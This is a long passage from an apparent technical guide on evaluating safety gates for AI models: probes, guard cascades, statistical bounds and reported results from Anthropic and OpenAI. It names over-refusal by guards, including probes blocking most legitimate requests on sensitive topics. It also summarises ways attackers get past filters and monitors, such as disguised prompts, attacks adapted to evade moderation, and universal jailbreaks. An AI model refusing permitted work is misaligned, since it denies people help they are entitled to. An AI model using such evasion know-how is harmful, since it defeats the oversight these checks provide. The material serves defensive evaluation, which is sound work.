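A probe can recognize dangerous topics very well but still struggle to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models, each on 100 clearly harmful and 100 ordinary requests. The probes separated a broad test set almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.996. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs, each containing a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

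In most pairs, the harmful request got the higher score, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold separated harmful requests from legitimate ones. The probes rarely blocked requests in XSTest, the benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, so an operator who relied on it would not have noticed the problem.

The training data probably caused much of the problem. Simple classifiers based on word counts also did worse on the matched pairs. When Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on such pairs, the probes learned the distinction. An operator who wants a probe to block requests by itself should therefore include many legitimate requests on sensitive topics in the training data. Without them, the probe is better suited to the topic screening described earlier, with a more capable guard making the final decision.

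### Escalating to a guard as capable as the model

A guard built from the protected model, or from an equally capable one, can in principle interpret anything the protected model can. Running it on every prompt would cost too much, so it is more practical to use it as the second stage of a cascade.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested such a cascade with a full-size guard as the second stage. Using a probe or a retrained final layer as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. For budgets of at most 5% of the full-size guard's cost, the probe was the best first stage.

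Kramár and colleagues built a cascade whose second stage was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the probe protected. The cascade could reach a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

A model that can interpret a request does not always judge it correctly. Youstra and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models to check encoded inputs that the models could decode. The models missed more than 11% of the harmful requests in each of two encodings. In the Google tests, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks, while Flash missed 8.6% with the same instructions. Pro also flagged fewer harmless security questions, so it may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as an attack. An operator still has to train or instruct a capable guard for the task and measure its error rates.

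As in any cascade, the full-size guard helps only with requests that the first stage passes to it. For encoded inputs, a probe is a better first stage than a small text guard because it uses the activations of the protected model, which has already decoded the input.

### What a probe depends on

A company that rents a model cannot run a probe on it unless the owner offers one, but it can still convert inputs, check answers or use a more capable text guard.

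A probe also has to be retrained for each new model, because the same activation can mean something different in another model. The best layer to probe also varies. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares probes for hostile instructions hidden in material such as search results. A middle layer worked best in three of the six models, but an early one worked best in another. Smaller updates may be less of a problem. Youstra and colleagues trained a probe on several fine-tuned versions of Llama, and it also worked on versions it had not been trained on. A text guard can run with a new model without retraining, but it needs a new comprehension audit.

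The most serious concern is that an attack might fool the probe along with the model. If a prompt leads the model to treat a weapons question as a routine safety exercise, its activations may also look like those for a safety exercise. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than separate guards under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. *AI Security Leaderboard*, however, argues that activation monitors are often harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's understanding of its response.

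A result from Youstra and colleagues suggests that hiding harm from every possible probe would be difficult. They trained a probe, removed the information it used from the activations, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker who evaded one probe might therefore still be caught by another, but the researchers did not test this against adaptive attackers. Until someone does, it is safer to also run a separate text guard, so that a prompt that misleads the model does not automatically get past every check.

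## Testing the gate before relying on it

An operator should run three tests, in order, before relying on a gate. A shadow deployment measures false positives on real traffic. A held-out test measures recall on kinds of harm that the guard did not see in training. Red-teaming shows whether people who adapt to the complete system can defeat it. The shadow deployment comes first because a gate that flags too many harmless requests will need a new threshold, which changes the results of the other two tests.

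### Recording verdicts without enforcing them

In a shadow deployment, the guard judges live requests and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them, while any existing safeguards keep running. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way for a month on the production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is how they got the flag rate of 0.05%. They also found that the first stage escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, a figure an operator needs to estimate running costs.

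Public conversations are a poor substitute for an operator's own traffic. The same team had set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset, but in production one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%, an almost twofold difference.

Reviewers should read a random sample of the flagged requests to check how many were harmless. They should also count the users affected, because 400 flags may come from 400 people or from one vaccine laboratory. Some people rephrase and resend refused requests, so the flag rate may rise once the operator starts enforcing the gate's verdicts. A shadow deployment can't measure recall, which needs a separate test.

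### Holding out whole categories and attack families

To measure recall, the operator needs harmful requests that the guard did not train on. Developers often shuffle all their labelled examples and set some aside for testing, but the test examples then closely resemble the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates results, using linear probes trained on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples. With shuffled data, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

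The probes may have learned partly to recognize where a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so identifying the source was enough to get the label right. One harmless dataset consisted of emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when it had trained on others from that dataset, and 17.4% when it had not.

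Results also varied widely between the held-out datasets. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks on AI agents but only 42.8% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A probe for a small Qwen model caught none of the attacks on agents. An operator should therefore report recall separately for each held-out dataset and give the most weight to the worst result.

To run such a test, the operator trains a copy of the guard without one category of harm, such as chemical weapons, and tests the copy on that category. The operator repeats this for every category and for every attack family, meaning a group of attacks that use the same technique. The operator can still train the deployed guard on everything, and the copies' results suggest how well it will handle new kinds of attack that aren't yet in anyone's training data. A company that buys a finished guard can't retrain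 it, so it has to write test cases of a kind the guard's developer is unlikely to have used.

Held-out tests can still be too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a guard against attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the guard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false positives. But all four families had the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. Holding out some sources of harmless prompts too would have made the false positive result more convincing.

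### What a clean result proves

Suppose a guard catches all n harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a gate misses nothing in n independent tests, an operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, and showing that recall is above 95% takes about 60.

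Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a gate, the subgroups might be languages. To show a miss rate below 0.1% in each of ten languages, an operator needs 3,000 tests without a miss in each, or 30,000 in total.

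Popular test sets are much smaller than this. AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on all 520 shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%. A system that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would still get a clean result 59% of the time.

Small tests also don't help much in choosing between good systems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 samples from a model typically contain no failures. If two models both show no failures, a researcher can put an upper limit on each model's failure rate but can't tell which fails less often.

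The 3/n bound assumes independent tests, but developers often write many prompts from one template, and a guard that misses one of them is likely to miss others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates and ρ is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 880 independent tests. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

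The operator also has to state what counts as one test. Kaur cites as an example Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers could calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which matters more to users.

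The 3/n bound applies only to the population that the operator sampled. Three thousand tests in English without a miss put no limit on the miss rate in Swahili. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them that could be used to check. In any case, an attacker can look for requests outside the sampled population, so the bound is little evidence of how reliably the gate will catch attacks.

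### When the test finds a few misses

Many tests do find some misses. When failures are rare and independent, the number found in a test approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, then:

P(k failures) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

A 95% Poisson interval contains the values of λ for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. Dividing its limits by the number of tests gives an interval for the failure rate. These are the results for 3,000 tests:

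| Misses found | 95% interval for the expected number | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.001% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.16% to 0.61% |

The first row has an upper limit of 3.7 instead of 3 because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the 3/n bound puts the whole 5% on one side.

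An operator who wants room for a miss can plan a larger test. With a one-sided bound again, showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 test requests if the guard misses one, or 6,300 if it misses two. The operator should choose the number beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound too low. An operator who retrains the guard on the requests it missed can't reuse them to test the new version and needs fresh ones.

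The same intervals apply to false positives. Ten flags in 10,000 harmless requests are consistent with a rate from 0.05% to 0.18%, while 1,000 flags in a million narrow the range to 0.094%–0.106%. This is a good reason to run a shadow deployment on a lot of traffic.

Poisson intervals also show when an apparent improvement may be luck. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 red-team queries to an older system, and one in 198,000 queries to their final system. The rate per query fell by almost three-quarters, but the intervals overlap, at 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries for the older system and 0.0001 to 0.028 for the final one. If both systems had the same true rate, red-teamers would find at most one of the 14 weaknesses in the final system about 15% of the time. Red-teamers build on their earlier queries, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

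### Comparing a cascade with a fair alternative

An operator who has built a cascade will want to know whether it beats a single guard. The comparison is unfair if the operator picks the single guard by looking at the test results.

Suppose guard A misses 4% of attacks in development and guard B misses 5%, so the operator would install A. On held-out categories, A misses 9%, B misses 6%, and a cascade misses 7%. The cascade does worse than B, the best single guard, but nobody could have known to choose B without the test labels. The cascade still improves on A, which the operator would otherwise have installed.

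Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured the size of this error for safety routers, which choose which of several models answers each request. They used data from HELM Safety, a benchmark with results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. For groups of 2 to 44 models, they compared the model that looked safest on the training data with the one that was safest on the test data.

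With random splits, choosing the comparison model on the test data instead of the training data lowered its rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 per 100 requests. With whole categories held out, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 per 100. There, the router produced more harm on average than the model chosen on the test data but less than the one chosen on the training data, so whether it beat the comparison model depended on how that model was chosen.

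Even the fair comparison did not show that choosing a model for each request helped much. The median difference was zero, and the router usually sent every held-out request to the model the operator would have chosen anyway.

Bhatti and Vaddina also tested cascades of answering models. Of 96 cascades, 16 reduced harm by up to 0.47 percentage points compared with the best alternative chosen on training data for the same planned budget. Thirteen of these remained as useful to users, but in 12 of the 13 the reduction in harm came from a good cheap model, and escalation added nothing. A team testing a cascade of guards should therefore also test its cheap guard alone. The team should choose every guard and threshold on development data, then test all the options on the same held-out categories.

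The study measured harmful answers from models, so its results don't estimate a guard's recall or false positive rate. The effect also varied a lot. Only three of seven safety datasets met the researchers' main criterion for a larger penalty with held-out groups. On HELM, the penalty for all 44 models fell from 0.113 to 0.012 when the researchers used only one of the benchmark's two AI judges.

### Testing filters around a complete model

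A gate also has to work with the protected model and any guard on its answers. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They collected 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then applied ten published jailbreak methods to seven models and checked the results with six filters. Five can check both prompts and answers, while GradSafe checks only prompts.

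At least one filter detected nearly all the attacks. The researchers conclude that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. But the filters' results varied widely. The first two columns of figures below show how each filter did on the plain prompts. The last column shows how often it flagged prompts from one attack that disguises the request, in a test with Mistral 7B.

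| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Disguised prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 43% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 0% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 99% |

A filter protects a service only if the service runs it. Although o3 could detect the disguised prompts, an operator who had installed OpenAI's moderation service would have caught only 3% of them at the input. If the same service had also checked the answers, 64% of the attempts would still have passed both checks.

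To benefit from all six filters, the operator would have to run all of them and block whatever any of them flagged. PromptGuard flags every harmless prompt in this test, so the service would refuse them all. Without PromptGuard, the other five would together refuse between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their errors overlap. These prompts share topics with harmful ones, so the rates on ordinary traffic would be lower. Running o3 on 10 million requests a day would also cost $96,000 a day, at the measured price of about one cent per sample.

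Most of these attacks were not designed to get past the filters. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues changed one attack to also try to get past OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. The attacker needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack requires, but 1.4 extra rounds is little work for an automated attacker.

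### Attacking the complete system

Red-teamers should attack the system as users will encounter it, with its final thresholds, streaming software, account bans and refusal messages. They should see everything a real attacker would see and have time to change their approach. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, contains a step-by-step plan for such evaluations.

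The 3/n bound is easy to misuse with red-teaming results. Kaur argues that a whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. If three independent teams all fail to defeat a gate, the 95% upper bound on a similar team's chance of success is 63%. If ten teams fail, the bound is 26%.

Failed campaigns can still be strong evidence if the red team is good at telling weak gates from strong ones. Kaur measures this with a ratio, which for a gate would be:

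evidence from one failed campaign = (1 − chance of defeating a weak gate) / (1 − chance of defeating a strong gate)

If a team defeats weak gates 90% of the time and strong gates 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the gate is weak to a ninth of what they were. If the team instead defeats strong gates 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that single failure, because the team fails at similar rates against weak and strong gates.

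The operator can estimate the first of these chances with a positive control, by asking the same team to attack a gate with known weaknesses, such as an earlier version. Kaur says AI companies routinely build suitable reference models for their evaluations but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and a poor check can miss successes or count too many. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none. In the repeated-request test by Nguyen and colleagues, a search for refusal phrases counted every request as eventually successful, twice the share that the AI evaluator found. An operator should have experts grade a sample of the answers, including some that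 the automated grader labeled harmless.

### Changes that void a result

Test results apply to one configuration of the guard, the protected model and the service around them. Some changes affect only part of the evidence:

| Change | What the operator should repeat |
|---|---|
| A more capable protected model | The comprehension audit, recall on requests the new model answers, and red-teaming |
| A new language or medium | All three tests, in that language or medium |
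| A new tool, such as running code | Recall on requests that use the tool, and red-teaming |
| A longer context window | Recall and false positives at the new lengths, and red-teaming |
| A threshold that flags more | False positives |
| A threshold that flags less | Recall and red-teaming |
| A retrained guard | All three tests |

An operator who has saved the guard's scores can recalculate recall and false positive rates for a new threshold without rerunning the guard. Red-teaming requires new work, because a less strict threshold may let through attacks that the red-teamers had abandoned.

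A vendor's tests may not cover a customer's configuration either. Microsoft trained and tested the main text models in its Azure content filter on eight languages. It warns that quality may vary in others and tells customers to run their own tests. The filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, and customers can change some of its settings separately for prompts and answers. Test results from the default setting in English would be of little use to a customer who serves Swahili speakers at a less strict setting.

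Developments outside the service can also make a test result out of date. AISI points to new agent frameworks, which may let users get more out of an existing model, and to newly discovered ways around safeguards. When a new attack becomes public, the operator should add it to the held-out families and test the gate again, even if nothing in the service has changed.

### When the guard does not answer

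A guard sometimes times out or crashes, and the operator has to decide whether the gate then passes or blocks the request. Tests should include these failures. *PACE* (2026), a study of a defence for AI agents, counted timeouts as technical failures and reported them as a separate rate. It excluded a result from its main table if more than 5% of the cases had technical failures. A gate with a 0.1% error budget needs a much lower limit.

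Suppose a guard misses 0.1% of harmful requests and times out on 0.5% of all requests. If the gate passes requests after a timeout, its miss rate rises to about 0.6%. If it blocks them, a service with 10 million requests a day refuses about 50,000 harmless ones, five times a 0.1% limit on false refusals. Timeouts may also be more common on very long inputs, so an attacker could learn to cause them.

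A cascade can handle isolated first-stage timeouts by sending the request to its second stage. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a system that uses this rule to screen water networks for cyberattacks and faults. If a call to its fast first stage fails, the system always sends the event for review. If the second stage also fails, blocking the request is safer when the potential harm is severe.

A long outage is harder to handle. In one hour, the example service receives about 417,000 requests, of which about four are harmful. If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, passing everything is as bad as about 42,000 false refusals, or a tenth as bad as blocking everything. If a missed harm is a million times as bad, passing everything is ten times as bad as blocking everything. The first calculation also assumes that attackers do not notice the outage, since anyone who did could send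 far more than four harmful requests.

If the topic classifier described earlier is still running, the operator could block only the requests it flags, about 16,000 an hour, and let the rest through. A backup guard or a less capable model could also take over. The operator should switch the guard off during testing to confirm that the gate then behaves as chosen.

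## What deployed gates have reported

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for gates in front of their public models, but measured different things. Anthropic compared four successive systems by cost, refusals and resistance to paid red-teamers. OpenAI describes its gate in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities, tests and safeguards.

### Anthropic's four systems

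Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the guards in these systems were small Claude models fine-tuned as classifiers.

| System | Guards | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | Claude Haiku 3.5 reads the request, and a smaller internal model reads the answer alone | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 reads the request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 |
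| Two-stage cascade | An internal model screens everything, and Claude Haiku 4.5, about three times as large, checks what it flags | Claude Opus 4 |
| Probe-led cascade | A linear probe screens everything, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checks what it flags | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The separate guards follow the earlier design of Sharma and colleagues. The protected model changed along with the guards, which complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues expect the change of model between the first two systems to have little effect, because resistance to jailbreaks depended mainly on the classifiers in earlier tests.

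In the probe-led cascade, the probe also contributes to the final verdict. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the raw scores of both stages:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the final score is −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% chance of harm. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

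The next table gives the main results, with costs relative to the separate guards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high on a grading rubric as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
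| Separate guards | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe-led cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

All four refused far less traffic than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured for their original system. The probe-led cascade was the cheapest, but it refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade. On a service with 10 million requests a day, it would refuse about 5,000, compared with about 3,600 for the two-stage cascade. Part of this difference may come from the traffic, since the systems ran at different times and in front of different models.

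In the probe-led cascade, the second stage prevents most false refusals. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

### Where the savings came from

The cost formula for a cascade, c₁ + e·c₂, explains most of the difference between the two cascades. If a Haiku 4.5 check costs 1, the first stage of the two-stage cascade costs about a third, and it escalates about 10% of traffic:

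two-stage cascade: 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. A probe costs almost nothing to run, so the probe-led cascade pays only for its escalations:

probe-led cascade: 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

That is about an eighth of the cost. Most of the saving comes from the free first stage. Cutting escalation from 10% to 5.5% with the old first stage would have saved only about 10%. Making the first stage free while still escalating 10% would have saved more than 75%.

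The two-stage cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but the updated Haiku 4.5 classifier alone cut the cost threefold, so adding a first stage accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, which roughly agrees given that the published figures are rounded. An operator who puts a guard a third as expensive in front of an existing one can expect to roughly halve the cost. A saving closer to fivefold would also require a cheaper second stage or better engineering.

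The relative and absolute figures for added compute are consistent. If the separate guards added 23.7% to the model's compute, as the original system of Sharma and colleagues did, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller protected model, because the Haiku guard would use the same amount of compute and the model itself would use less.

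### What the vulnerability counts can settle

The probe-led cascade had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but red-teamers found so few in any system that the rates are very uncertain. These are the rates with 95% Poisson intervals:

| System | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
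| Two-stage cascade | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe-led cascade | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, so the counts alone are not enough to rank the systems. The three newer systems, which all read the request and answer together, are especially hard to tell apart. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these three. If the three were equally robust, the expected counts would be 1.8, 4.6 and 1.6, close to the actual 2, 5 and 1.

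There is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. If the separate guards had the same true rate as the three newer systems combined, a gap this large in favour of the newer systems would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the calculation treats the discoveries as independent and the three systems were combined only after the results were known. The strongest result for the probe-led cascade is therefore its low cost. It appears to be about as robust as the other exchange-based systems and costs a small fraction as much to run.

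Anthropic also changed its red-teaming programme before testing the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight test questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for attacks that worked on many questions and less for those that worked on a few. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. But Anthropic also replaced participants' limited credits with credit-free access, which may have led them to send more queries for each idea. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the guard were no better.

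The query counts also depend on a filter. Anthropic counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the guard.

Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the system with separate guards. One attack got all eight answers from the system with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the probe-led cascade took 30 hours to find.

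Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-led cascade, about ten months of full-time work for one person. Finding one vulnerability in that time is consistent with a true rate as high as one per 310 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time would find one in less than a week on average. A state or a well-funded group could easily spend more effort than these participants did.

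### Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic says in its summary that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the probe-led cascade. This is true only if a universal jailbreak must get answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. Red-teamers did find one by that definition, since every high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions.

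The stricter definition is reasonable if an attacker needs an answer to every question, since one missing step could stop a weapons project. But an attacker who has six of the eight answers may be able to find the other two elsewhere. An operator who reads "no universal jailbreak" in a vendor's report should ask how many questions an attack had to answer, and in how much detail.

The result also depends on who is attacking. The two-stage cascade passed the same strict test in the paid programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it. The paper does not report whether those experts also attacked the probe-led cascade, so their success is a reason for caution about that system too.

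The team also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, as in the public test of the original system.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage screens for a topic, whereas Anthropic's first stages screen for harm or attempted jailbreaks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early version of this screening, which covered all traffic to an agent that could browse the web and run programs. A fast classifier checked whether content concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning model categorized the agent's response and determined whether the user could see it.

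The categories separate requests that a simple topic filter would group together. Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing a biological agent that can reproduce, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. The monitor checked user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

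OpenAI published these results for the two stages in July 2025. The system has changed since then, so they are useful mainly as history:

| Stage | What it distinguished | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from other subjects | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk help from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Under the product rule for cascades, the gate's total recall is the topic classifier's recall times the monitor's recall on the harmful cases that the classifier sends on. OpenAI did not measure the second number, so the product of the two recalls it reported, about 80%, may not be the gate's total recall. It tested the classifier on examples that resembled production traffic, most of them presumably harmless, and the monitor on a separate set of difficult cases. Some of these were jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor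 had missed, and others were close to the boundary between high-risk and low-risk help.

The true combined recall could be higher or lower than 80%. The monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of blunt requests for weapons help, because they are easier than its test cases. But the topic classifier's 96% is its recall on biology in general, so an attacker who disguises the subject could get past it much more often, and the monitor would never check those requests.

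A false positive from the topic classifier mainly wastes computing time, while one from the monitor can block a legitimate answer. At these rates, the classifier escalates about 1.3 items for every biology item in the traffic (0.960 divided by 0.737). About a third of the monitor's flags on the test set were mistakes, but this share would be different on real traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer and most harmless ones are easier to judge.

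Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs attacked early versions of this gate and made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Over four rounds of testing and fixes, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI patched all seven before release and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing.

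FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

### The same design for cybersecurity

OpenAI used the same two stages for cybersecurity in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it released in March 2026. The topic classifier detected cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard judged the answer. The policy again had three levels: legitimate or educational work, powerful techniques that both defenders and attackers use, and clearly harmful actions such as stealing credentials. For this model, OpenAI blocked high-risk messages only on some products and for some customers, and the check ran alongside the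 answer instead of before it.

With GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI also used the monitor to restrict work that was not clearly malicious. Users outside its programme for verified security professionals could no longer get help with large-scale automated vulnerability searches or with chaining several exploits together, so the threshold for blocking depended partly on who was asking. The sections on the monitor in these two cards do not report its recall, precision or false positive rate.

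The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several turns. OpenAI made several changes in response, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked.

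OpenAI also ran its own campaigns with outside experts and reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from them. This is useful evidence that the fixes worked on known attacks, but much weaker evidence about new ones.

The six hours is not directly comparable to the 30 hours for Anthropic's probe-led cascade, because the institute's testers are specialists who had attacked OpenAI's safeguards before, while Anthropic's figure comes from a paid public programme. The subjects and the criteria for success also differed. Still, six hours is short enough that an operator could not assume only a very persistent attacker would succeed.

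In biology, sustained attacks by experts sometimes got GPT-5.5 to give disallowed help, but its monitor identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks.

### The gate on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI classifies as having Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Its gate still has a topic stage and a reasoning monitor, but the topic stage now combines an updated version of the older topic classifiers with new classifiers that use the protected model's activations. It escalates content if any classifier flags it. This should catch more requests than either kind of classifier alone, but also cause more escalations.

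OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to interrupt answers in higher-risk settings, a method it introduced with two of its GPT-5.6 models. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a slower, separate check judges the content. The answer then either resumes or stops. A false alarm therefore causes a delay instead of a refusal, and harmful text does not keep appearing during the check.

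OpenAI tested the monitor on difficult examples that its staff and outside specialists had checked. They included borderline cases from production, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real traffic. The reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The protected model had become much more capable since then, so the capability gap between it and the reasoning monitor may have grown, though the activation classifiers could partly make up for this.

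OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated red-teaming, counting only the compute used by the model under attack. The attackers often had access to internal policies and the model's reasoning. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. But new searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

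Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get disallowed help and also considered how much ability the model kept. If the four campaigns count as independent tests, the 95% upper bound on a similar firm's chance of success is 53%. The extra access makes their failure stronger evidence than this bound alone, but OpenAI does not report how often the same firms succeed against a gate with known weaknesses.

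### What tighter safeguards cost legitimate users

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards running. It used BioTIER, the biology test described earlier, and counted a response as a refusal if a panel of AI models judged that the response did not substantively answer the request.

| Guarded system | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
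|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The share of harmful requests that got an answer fell by about half, while the share of harmless requests refused rose almost fivefold. These requests come from a specialized test; a refusal rate of 4.7% would be unacceptable across all of a service's traffic. The figures combine the model's own refusals with the gate's blocks, so they do not show which became stricter.

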